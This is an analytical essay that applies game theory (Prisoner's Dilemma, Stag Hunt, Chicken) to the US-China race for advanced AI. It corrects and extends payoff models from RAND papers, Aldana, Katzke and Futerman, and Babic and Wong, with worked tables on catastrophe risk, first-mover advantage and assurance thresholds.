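In RAND's model, AGI arrives whether or not the countries cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, considers a stricter kind of restraint, in which neither country builds superintelligence. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash thought restraint would make sense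 only for someone who put the chance of catastrophe well above 50%, since a country that kept a promise not to build superintelligence would be defenceless if the other secretly built one that worked.

The post assigns W to winning with an AI that stays under control, L to losing to a rival's controlled AI, and D to a catastrophe, which is the same for both sides. L and D are negative, and if nobody builds, the payoff is 0. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control. A country that is sure its rival will hold back can either hold back too and get 0, or build alone, which brings W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q. Building alone is the worse choice if q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W, or in other words if

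q > W / (W + |D|).

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below that boundary and a Stag Hunt above it. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 50%, which is Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post calls nine a conservative guess, since a catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction.

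L, which measures how bad it would be to lose, does not appear in this boundary, even though losing was Ash's main worry. The boundary depends only on what a country would do if it knew its rival was holding back, and in that case the country can't lose the race. L affects S and P, the payoffs when the rival races, but not R or T, the payoffs when the rival holds back.

It still affects how much assurance a country needs. Suppose W is 10, D is −90 and q is 20%, comfortably above the boundary of 10%. The threshold, worked out from the post's payoffs, rises steeply as losing gets worse:

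| Payoff from losing (L) | R | T | P | S | Boundary for q | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 10% | 44% |
| −30 | 0 | −10 | −26 | −42 | 10% | 62% |
| −90 | 0 | −10 | −50 | −90 | 10% | 80% |

A government that thinks defeat by its rival would be as bad as the end of humanity is still in a Stag Hunt here, but it would need to be 80% sure that the other side would hold back before it did the same. So the post is right that Ash's fear doesn't turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, though Ash is also right that the fear is an obstacle to an agreement. The required confidence is also high when the game is only just past the boundary into a Stag Hunt. With L at −10 and q at 11%, it is 90%.

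The cost of losing drops out only because restraint here means that nobody builds. In RAND's model, two countries that both hold back still compete and one will come second, so the payoff from being second helps decide the game. With A at 100, x at 0.3 and c at 15, the game is a Stag Hunt if B is 40. If B falls to 10, k rises from 12 to 18 and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each side is sure the other will comply, fear of losing can therefore undermine an agreement to slow down but not an agreement to stop.

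The post also assumes that a country which builds alone is certain to win the race. In reality, its rival might find out and restart its own programme. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for this by assuming that the first country to break an agreement might still lose the race that follows. It values the agreement at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and, as an example, winning at 2. If losing is also worth 0, a country with a 90% chance of winning gains by cheating when the risk of catastrophe is below about 44%. If the rival notices quickly and the chance of winning is only 50%, the country gains nothing by cheating, even with no risk of catastrophe.

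The ratio of |D| to W is harder to settle. One reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. The reader added that for an ageing leader, getting superintelligence quickly might be the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The author replied that government leaders, at least, don't take life extension into account. The post also assumes that winning is exactly as good as losing is bad. If winning is better than that and q is very low, both sides would gain on average from a race, and the game is Deadlock.

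The post cites the heads of AI companies as evidence that the people in charge take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, the game is a Stag Hunt only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Musk also lead companies, whereas the players in the model are governments.

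### An early version

Ehrik Aldana's 2018 essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination* had already used payoffs to determine the game, building each one from the benefit a country expects from AI minus the harm it expects. In his example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries think the benefits outweigh the harms, and each is more confident in its own ability to build a beneficial AI than in its rival's. A Stag Hunt is supposed to arise when both think the possible harm is much greater than the possible benefit. This condition is close to RAND's comparison of c with k.

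His numbers for the Stag Hunt produce a Harmony game because of the formulas he uses to calculate payoffs. In these formulas, v is the expected value to a country of a joint programme, and n is the expected value of its own programme. If both countries cooperate, each gets v. A country that defects alone keeps its share of the joint programme and adds the value of its own, so it gets v + n. If its rival defects, a country gets v by cooperating or n by defecting, minus the expected harm from the rival's programme in either case.

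In a Stag Hunt, each side does better by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. The first condition requires n to be below zero, and the second requires n to be above v. Both can be true only if v is also negative, meaning that the joint programme is worse than having no AI at all. Aldana assumes that the joint programme is beneficial, so his formulas can't produce a Stag Hunt.

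What they lack is any cost of losing. A country that cooperates while its rival races ahead still gets its full share of the joint programme and suffers only if the rival's AI goes wrong. A rival's success does it no harm. Subtracting 6 from the payoff of a country left behind in this way is enough to repair the example:

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, as published | 0.19 | −4.81 | −10.1 | −4.91 | Harmony |
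| Country B, as published | 2.71 | 2.51 | −10.4 | −7.49 | Harmony |
| Country A, with a cost of losing | 0.19 | −4.81 | −10.1 | −10.91 | Stag Hunt |
| Country B, with a cost of losing | 2.71 | 2.51 | −10.4 | −13.49 | Stag Hunt |

The mistake affects Aldana's policy recommendation, which is to move the two countries into a Stag Hunt by persuading the public and political elites that AI could be catastrophic. Persuasion would be enough in his example, but if losing harms the country that loses, each country also needs assurance that its rival will cooperate.

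### What governments believe

Aldana's variables are all beliefs, such as the probability country A assigns to country B building a harmful AI. The variables in the other models should be read as beliefs too, because no government knows the true values of A, B, c or q and each can act only on its own estimates. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about their model, and Abraham and colleagues write that the two countries' shared perceptions of risk and reward determine which game they are in.

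In the RAND example, suppose the true danger is 30 but both governments believe it is 5. They think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they race, and each gets 40 when it could have had 70. If only one of them makes this mistake and the other knows about it, both still race.

Overestimating the danger does less harm than underestimating it, and in this model it can leave both governments better off. If the true danger is 5 and both believe it is 30, they may hold back and get 70 each, whereas they would race and get 65 each if they knew the truth. A government that discovered the truth before the other did could do better still.

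Governments may also give the danger too little weight because it seems distant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the race a Prisoner's Dilemma on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is only a prospective one. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so c is in effect zero and racing is always the better move. This may describe how security officials think, but it doesn't show that they are right, and adding a large enough danger to the formula produces a Stag Hunt. Even without the danger, the formula gives a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the multiple is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, each country cares more about its own capability than about its rival's and prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, which is Deadlock.

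The value of racing is also hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so countries will probably judge the balance of power differently. In RAND's terms, they may disagree about both x and A − B, and even governments that agree about the danger could believe they were in different games.

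Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They cite three pieces of evidence from 2023: an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction; and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November. This is decent evidence that people worry more about c than they did. But the threshold is k/c, and the same years may have convinced governments that being first is worth more, so if both estimates doubled, the threshold would stay the same.

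Finally, a government has to estimate its rival's payoffs, because these determine how likely the rival is to hold back. Plous (1993) argued in *The Nuclear Arms Race* that the United States and the Soviet Union were in what he called a perceptual dilemma. Each side most wanted mutual arms reductions and most feared disarming alone, but believed that the other's first choice was to arm while its opponent disarmed. Each therefore had Stag Hunt preferences but thought its opponent had Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. In the notation used here, each side's threshold was below 100%, but its estimate of p was close to zero, so it armed. The other side took this as confirmation that its rival preferred to arm.

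The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate but had to use stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. Politicians may also describe their own side's wishes as more generous than their actions would be. For the 1993 article, he asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what the two superpowers' leaders wanted, so the results measure how outsiders saw the rivalry.

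Plous (1987) also tested the idea in an experiment, reported in a second article with the same title, that compared a strategy of carrying on as usual with one of disarmament initiatives. Carrying on as usual kept people competing in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the perceptual dilemma. The initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as one would expect if people in the perceptual dilemma needed only a reason to change their minds about the other side.

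## The argument that it is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Officials, companies and analysts have since argued for parts of the same case, which has four premises:

1. The country that builds the most advanced AI first gains a large and lasting advantage.
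2. Racing markedly raises a country's chance of being first.
3. The shared danger that racing adds is smaller than the gain from racing, or governments think it is.
4. No outside power can enforce a promise to hold back.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the gain from racing alone (k) is large. If premise 3 is also true, k is greater than the shared danger (c), so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Premise 4 is that nobody will step in to change the payoffs.

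### How long a lead would last

Aschenbrenner's example for premise 1 is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, won the ground war in a hundred hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

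Similar ideas were already popular in Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policy circles there came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration called its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises it for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. But the plan makes a more modest prediction in a sentence quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), which says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will gain broad economic and military benefits. That need not be the country that builds AGI first.

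Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It expects an advantage in compute to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. But it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue.

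So far the American lead has been short. Anthropic says it is "at least several months". AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says that Chinese developers usually trail by just months, at a fraction of the cost, which makes a lasting and decisive American advantage unlikely. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models, and that governments could make all three harder.

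A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if it grew. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economies, one of which starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. Each advantage can increase the others, while copying and catch-up investment shrink them. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and recorded the income gap after 20 years. The ranges below cover economies where investment adjusts quickly and ones where it adjusts slowly.

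| Initial head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs in which it tends to grow but stays below 100-fold | Runs in which it reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a permanent lead is, because they depend heavily on how strongly a lead in AI technology is assumed to reinforce itself. Sytsma drew this strength evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values make the lead self-reinforcing, which is enough on its own to make the gap grow. Roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing research reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the others. If AI research starts to feed on itself faster than rivals can copy the results, a country only a few months behind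 may not be able to keep up.

A defender of premise 1 doesn't have to be sure this will happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that being first is worth 300 more than being second, and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing more. The average first-mover advantage is then 60, the same as in the earlier examples where k was 12. This is probably the best reply to people who point out how short past leads have been, but the defender must then also count unlikely catastrophes.

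Even an enormous economic lead might not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), disagrees. He argues that nobody could test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race would keep its nuclear deterrent, which is its most important protection.

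His objection also weakens Tan's model, in which a worse catastrophe would not slow the race. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because the victim can retaliate. He assumes that the winner of the AGI race would be so dominant that nobody could retaliate. But Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, points out that a government might attack because it believed its rival was about to gain such dominance, even if the belief was false. Belief in Premise 1 could therefore drive a race even if the premise is false.

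### Inventing first or using most

Some critics of premise 1 accept that AI will bring great advantages but think they will go to the country that uses it most widely. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* makes this argument about the economy and says China is probably ahead. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has had more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for broad use of AI rather than AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese developers as it does Silicon Valley. It adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this would sometimes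 not be feasible.

If these critics are right, the second country to build AGI could still do very well from it. That would bring B close to A and make k small. Anthropic answers that the most capable models also tend to attract the most users, so invention and use are hard to separate, but it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. In Sytsma's model, wide use can also make a lead grow, because experience improves the technology and better technology spreads further. But this loop by itself produced a hundredfold gap in only two of the 4,000 runs. A country that was late to invent AGI but quick to use it would therefore have a good chance of catching up, unless the inventor's research had begun to speed itself up.

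### Whether racing makes a country first

Aschenbrenner's case for premise 2 is mostly about what China could do if it tried. Over the previous decade, he wrote, China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it could build more data centres than the United States. It could also steal the algorithms it lacked, because American laboratories were poorly protected. He expected both governments to make an all-out effort once they understood what AGI would mean. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that the forecasts about computing and energy have been more accurate than the political ones. Aschenbrenner did not foresee the commercial deals and looser export controls that followed.

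Premise 2 looks weaker for China in light of an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A country that far behind might have little chance of coming first even if it raced as hard as it could.

Theft weakens the premise for the United States. If Chinese developers can copy American advances, an American sprint also speeds up China's progress. In the earlier example based on RAND's model, k was 12 and a shared danger of 5 left the countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If copying raises the value of second place from 40 to 85, k falls to 3, and the same danger makes the game a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 60%.

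People who want America to win therefore want to stop the copying. Aschenbrenner would lock down the laboratories, and Anthropic wants governments to punish distillation and close the gaps in chip controls. If these measures worked, second place would be worth less and k would rise again. So a policy that protects an American lead can help create the Prisoner's Dilemma its supporters say they are responding to.

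### Whether the danger is smaller than the gain

Some advocates of racing take the danger seriously and think a large lead would reduce it. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" while AI is rapidly improving itself, but thinks they would be greatest in a close race. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make sure it could trust its systems, whereas one with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. Anthropic likewise argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models too soon and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

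RAND's model doesn't allow for this, because the danger there is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that two racers create a danger of 20 but a lone racer, having pulled safely ahead, creates a danger of only 5:

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any racing adds 20; second place worth 40 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | Stag Hunt |
| A lone racer adds 5, two add 20; second place worth 40 | 70 | 77 | 50 | 53 | Chicken |
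| A lone racer adds 5, two add 20; second place worth 10 | 55 | 68 | 35 | 32 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Aschenbrenner's view of the danger is enough to put T above R. But it also makes a close race so unattractive that a country might prefer to let its rival win, which would make the game Chicken. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if defeat is also very bad, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would be. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent and impose its will on other countries.

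But only one country can have the healthy lead. If officials in Beijing accepted the same reasoning, they would try to get ahead too, and the result would be the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. He would reply that the United States is already ahead and must stay there. Even then, it would have to use some of its lead to work on safety, and its companies would still be competing with one another. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security.

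### What the lack of enforcement adds

Premise 4 has the most support. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either country could break out of one too easily. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look so alike that inspectors would have to examine military and economic secrets. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) finds little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries but argues that they should pursue one.

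But a Stag Hunt has no outside enforcer either, so the absence of one can't show that T is above R. Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty does not separate the incentive to race ahead from "the fear that others will act on this incentive". The incentive would defeat a treaty in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the fear could defeat one in a Stag Hunt too.

*A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (Sheng, 2025), an article by a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, also describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in this case on two levels. On the first, each government puts its own development ahead of the common interest. On the second, both may recognise that they would gain by cooperating, but distrust prevents them. The first level could well be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the second sounds more like a Stag Hunt. Sheng's remedy, a standing dialogue that builds trust in small steps, would suit the second.

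Defenders of premise 4 can reply that a quick breakout raises T as well as frightening the other side, because cheating is more likely to succeed if a country can win before its rival responds. If the prize is large enough, T could exceed R. The argument then depends on how fast a cheating country could win, and therefore on premises 1 and 2.

### Root's sabotage game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China and adds complications one at a time. In the first version, the two countries choose once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Cooperation here seems closer to leaving each other's AI programmes alone than to slowing them down, since it maximises growth. The result therefore doesn't show that mutual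 restraint would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a country that expected sabotage would have less reason to trust its rival to keep any agreement.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In our notation, such weapons would raise T for the country that got them and lower S for the one that didn't. They make competition fiercer, much as Aschenbrenner expects.

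Root's finding about repetition is more surprising. Skyrms showed that the prospect of future rounds can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. A lasting lead, for example, could undo Skyrms's result. In his example, a constant defector who meets a cooperative player earns 4 once and then 2 a round, for a total of 7, slightly less than the 7.5 from cooperating. If winning the first round raised the defector's payoff in every later round from 2 to 3, its total would be 8.5. Defection would then be the better plan against either opponent, so the repeated game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma too.

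Pre-emptive strikes add to the instability, because a country that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Sytsma's results show why it might not want to wait. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, strong measures to hold back the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12% of those with it. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but still recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first.

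Others hope that the threat of sabotage would keep both countries from racing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project to avoid losing all its power, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Root's single-shot game cannot include such a threat because neither country sees the other's choice before making its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects mutual deterrence to slow both countries down, but warns that better surveillance could make secret sabotage impossible. A government might then consider firing missiles at a data centre, at the risk of nuclear escalation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

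Root's last version adds dangers that accumulate, including misuse, the spread of AI to other actors, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation. For example, suppose that k is 12, that a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 500, and that each year of racing adds a 2% chance of one. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the race lasts one year, because c is 10, but it becomes a Stag Hunt if the race lasts two years, because c is then almost 20. This assumes that the countries are competing for a single prize however long the race takes. If every year brought new gains, k would grow too. Root also has in mind something narrower than a general slowdown, namely cooperation to support nonproliferation, which the two countries could pursue while continuing to race each other.

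## The argument that it is a Stag Hunt

People who call the rivalry a Stag Hunt have to show that R is greater than T. The shared-danger argument is that T is low because racing is so dangerous that a country would do worse by racing alone than by holding back along with its rival. The shared-gains argument is that R is high because the two countries could get things by cooperating that neither could get alone. The first is mostly about restraint and the second is mostly about trade, standards and communication, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

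### Turning the case for racing against itself

Grace (2026) states the shared-danger idea briefly in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writing that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest argument for it in *The Manhattan Trap*. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of racing such as Aschenbrenner, without trying to prove that superintelligence is coming or would be decisive. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to bring war, loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power.

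The danger of war follows from what "decisive" means. A country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be at its rival's mercy, so a decisive system has to defeat nuclear deterrence. If China's leaders saw the United States about to build one, they might attack its data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without this risk:

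- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret. But its electricity use, its buildings and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked.
- China might think it could still win. But that requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety.

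This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's argument that a two-year lead would leave time for safety. If he is right about what superintelligence can do, China would also have those two years to respond, knowing it was losing.

However, the danger of war gives the two countries less reason to end a race than to avoid starting one. In the earlier example based on RAND's model, any racing created a danger of 20, and the game was a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 60%. Suppose a lone racer still creates a danger of 20, but two close racers create only 10, because neither is desperate enough to attack. R, T and S stay at 70, 62 and 38, but P rises from 50 to 60, which raises the threshold to 73%. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a close race makes loss of control more likely, which would lower P again.

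Their evidence that a country would really attack is thin. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a war game don't face the losses of a real war. And if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, China would have much less reason to strike, but the United States would also have much less reason to race. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the risk of preventive action may rise if rivals perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. This would restrain how the United States uses AI rather than whether it develops it, but it could still help by making it less frightening to be behind.

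Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. They argue that, on the assumption that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system that could overwhelm the world's strongest militaries could also overwhelm the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to outclass every other advanced AI, which suggests a sudden jump in capability, because gradual gains would spread to other countries or give them time to interfere. Methods of control that worked before the jump might not work after it. The cooperation they have in mind is not building superintelligence at all, so all of this danger counts against racing, not only the extra danger that comes from haste.

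Power concentration is the weakest of the three arguments that the game is a Stag Hunt. Whoever controlled a decisive system could overpower Congress and the courts as easily as they could a foreign army. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an adaptation of the paper, says the usual limits on the executive would become "merely advisory". That is a serious reason for Americans to oppose a race. But the officials who choose whether to race may be the ones who would gain the power, and the Chinese Communist Party is not trying to preserve a liberal democracy, though its leaders might still worry about the engineers and generals who ran the project. Mutual restraint is stable only if both governments rank R above T, so the Stag Hunt argument has to rest mainly on war and loss of control.

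### From nine in ten to one in nine

Katzke and Futerman say that a non-negligible probability of any of these dangers is enough to make both countries prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. But one of their own examples shows that a country with this preference may still build it. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it would build, because its risk of ruin is 10% if it builds and 20% if it doesn't.

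They tell this story to explain why a rational state might endanger all of humanity. They contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. The story also contains a Stag Hunt. If survival scores 1 and ruin scores 0, the United States gets 1 when neither country builds. If it builds, it gets 0.9 whatever China does, because it is close enough to finish first. If it holds back and China builds, it gets 0. Building is the hare, a fairly safe option whose payoff doesn't depend on the other hunter. The assurance threshold is 90%, and the United States in the example is only 80% sure that China will hold back, so it builds.

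With these payoffs, the threshold is one minus the risk of losing control by building. If that risk were 1%, the United States would need to be 99% sure that China would not build. If the risk were 50%, the United States would need to be only 50% sure.

Once corrected, the payoff table in the same paper gives a very different figure. As printed, a country that holds back alone gets 2 and the country that races against it gets 0. Holding back is better whatever the other country does (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), so the table describes a form of Harmony, in which neither country needs any assurance. But Katzke and Futerman write that a country does better to race if the other is racing, so they almost certainly printed the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round.

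| | R | T | P | S | Game | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table as printed | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Harmony | None needed |
| Table with T and S exchanged | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 1/9, or 11% |
| Example with risks of 10% and 20% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 90% |

The numbers in the table are only illustrations, so neither 11% nor 90% is an estimate. But Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on the threshold being low. They say it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and since they think this gap is enormous, they conclude that an agreement could work even if monitoring were far from perfect. The AI Frontiers article likewise says that states would tolerate less perfect verification if the consequences of racing were worse.

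That is true if the consequences are a danger that both countries share, but not if the consequence is defeat. In the earlier payoffs from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, making defeat nine times as bad widened the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing from 18 to 50, but it also raised the threshold from 44% to 80%. Katzke and Futerman's assumption of a decisive advantage makes defeat about as bad as it can be. So their premises push the threshold up as well as down, but they discuss only the downward push.

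Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman with helping to shift the debate from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a trust dilemma. Their own model shows how much the assumption of a decisive advantage matters. In the winner-takes-all case described earlier, the game became a Stag Hunt once a catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. Their formulas lower that threshold to about 0.8 if a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, while keeping the race winner-takes-all, has about the same effect. In this model, someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, or that it is possible, therefore has less reason to race. But the model leaves out war, which those same doubts would make less likely.

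### Gains that neither country can get alone

For Babic and Wong, who hardly mention catastrophe, the stag is both preventing dangerous mistakes and developing AI commercially for the public's benefit. Such mistakes include an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other, or a reckless use of AI in a conflict. To achieve both goals, Babic and Wong recommend international institutions that can settle disputes, with a role for medium-sized powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India.

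Babic and Wong base their argument for the Stag Hunt on the kind of economic good AI is. They say a race is over something rivalrous, meaning that only one side can enjoy it, and non-excludable, meaning that neither side can easily keep the other from it. But they argue that AI models are excludable, because OpenAI was able to shut out Chinese users, and non-rivalrous, because anyone can run DeepSeek's models without taking them away from anyone else. According to Babic and Wong, some economists call a situation with goods of this kind a Stag Hunt.

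But the order of the payoffs defines a Stag Hunt, and the type of good does not. Rousseau's deer would fail Babic and Wong's test, because one hunter can't eat venison that another has eaten. And goods that pass it can produce other games. Suppose each country has an AI tool that it could share without losing the use of it, or could refuse to share, and that each tool is worth 3 to the other country:

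| Effect of sharing on the country that shares | Extra benefit if both share | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1, because its rival is stronger | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Loses 1, because its rival is stronger | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Stag Hunt |
| Gains 1, because its tool wins users | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

The tools are non-rivalrous and excludable in every row. The middle row is a Stag Hunt because it has a benefit that appears only if both countries share, just as the hunters catch a deer only if both stay.

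Babic and Wong also say that cooperation can yield more than working alone. That puts R above P, which is true in a Prisoner's Dilemma too. The race they reject as a model for AI is a game of Chicken, taken from the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Even if they are right that AI is not like this, it could still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

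Babic came closer to the claim they need in *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Policy Prompt. He said the space race had clear conditions for winning, but with AI "it's not clear that you gain something by not cooperating". In effect, he doubts that T is above R. That doubt is reasonable for a race with a single finish line, but weaker if being ahead helps a country extend its lead, as in Sytsma's model, because a country could then gain a great deal by staying ahead even if nobody were ever declared the winner.

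Some of the cooperation they describe does look like a Stag Hunt. Two governments that want to avoid accidental escalation need a channel that both will answer, and a country that reveals how its military uses AI takes a risk that benefits it most if the other does the same. Commercial cooperation is different, because a profitable sale is worth making whether or not the other country does anything in return. The two kinds of cooperation can also move in opposite directions. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says the administration has rolled back AI governance to win, while accepting more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers.

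A LawAI commentary makes a more ambitious proposal, a joint American and Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it so that it remained the best in the world. Leaks between the two countries' researchers would be welcome, because every shared idea would add to the "pot" of AI development. If the laboratory absorbed all serious work, neither country could get ahead of the other, so neither would gain by racing. But either country could use what it learned there in a side project of its own. As in Aldana's formulas, it would still have its share of the joint programme, so T exceeds R whenever the side project is worth anything. A bigger pot would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, so the strongest version of shared gains works against the restraint that Katzke and Futerman want.

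### Leaders who do not believe in the danger

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand superintelligence, and real ones may not. Their argument is harder to apply to a leader who believes that superintelligence would be decisive but not that anyone could lose control of it. For this leader, much of the shared danger disappears, but the danger of war remains. If American engineers could reliably control a superintelligence, China would have even more reason to stop them from finishing it. So the argument from war can persuade a leader who dismisses warnings about runaway AI, provided that this leader thinks the other side also believes superintelligence would be decisive.

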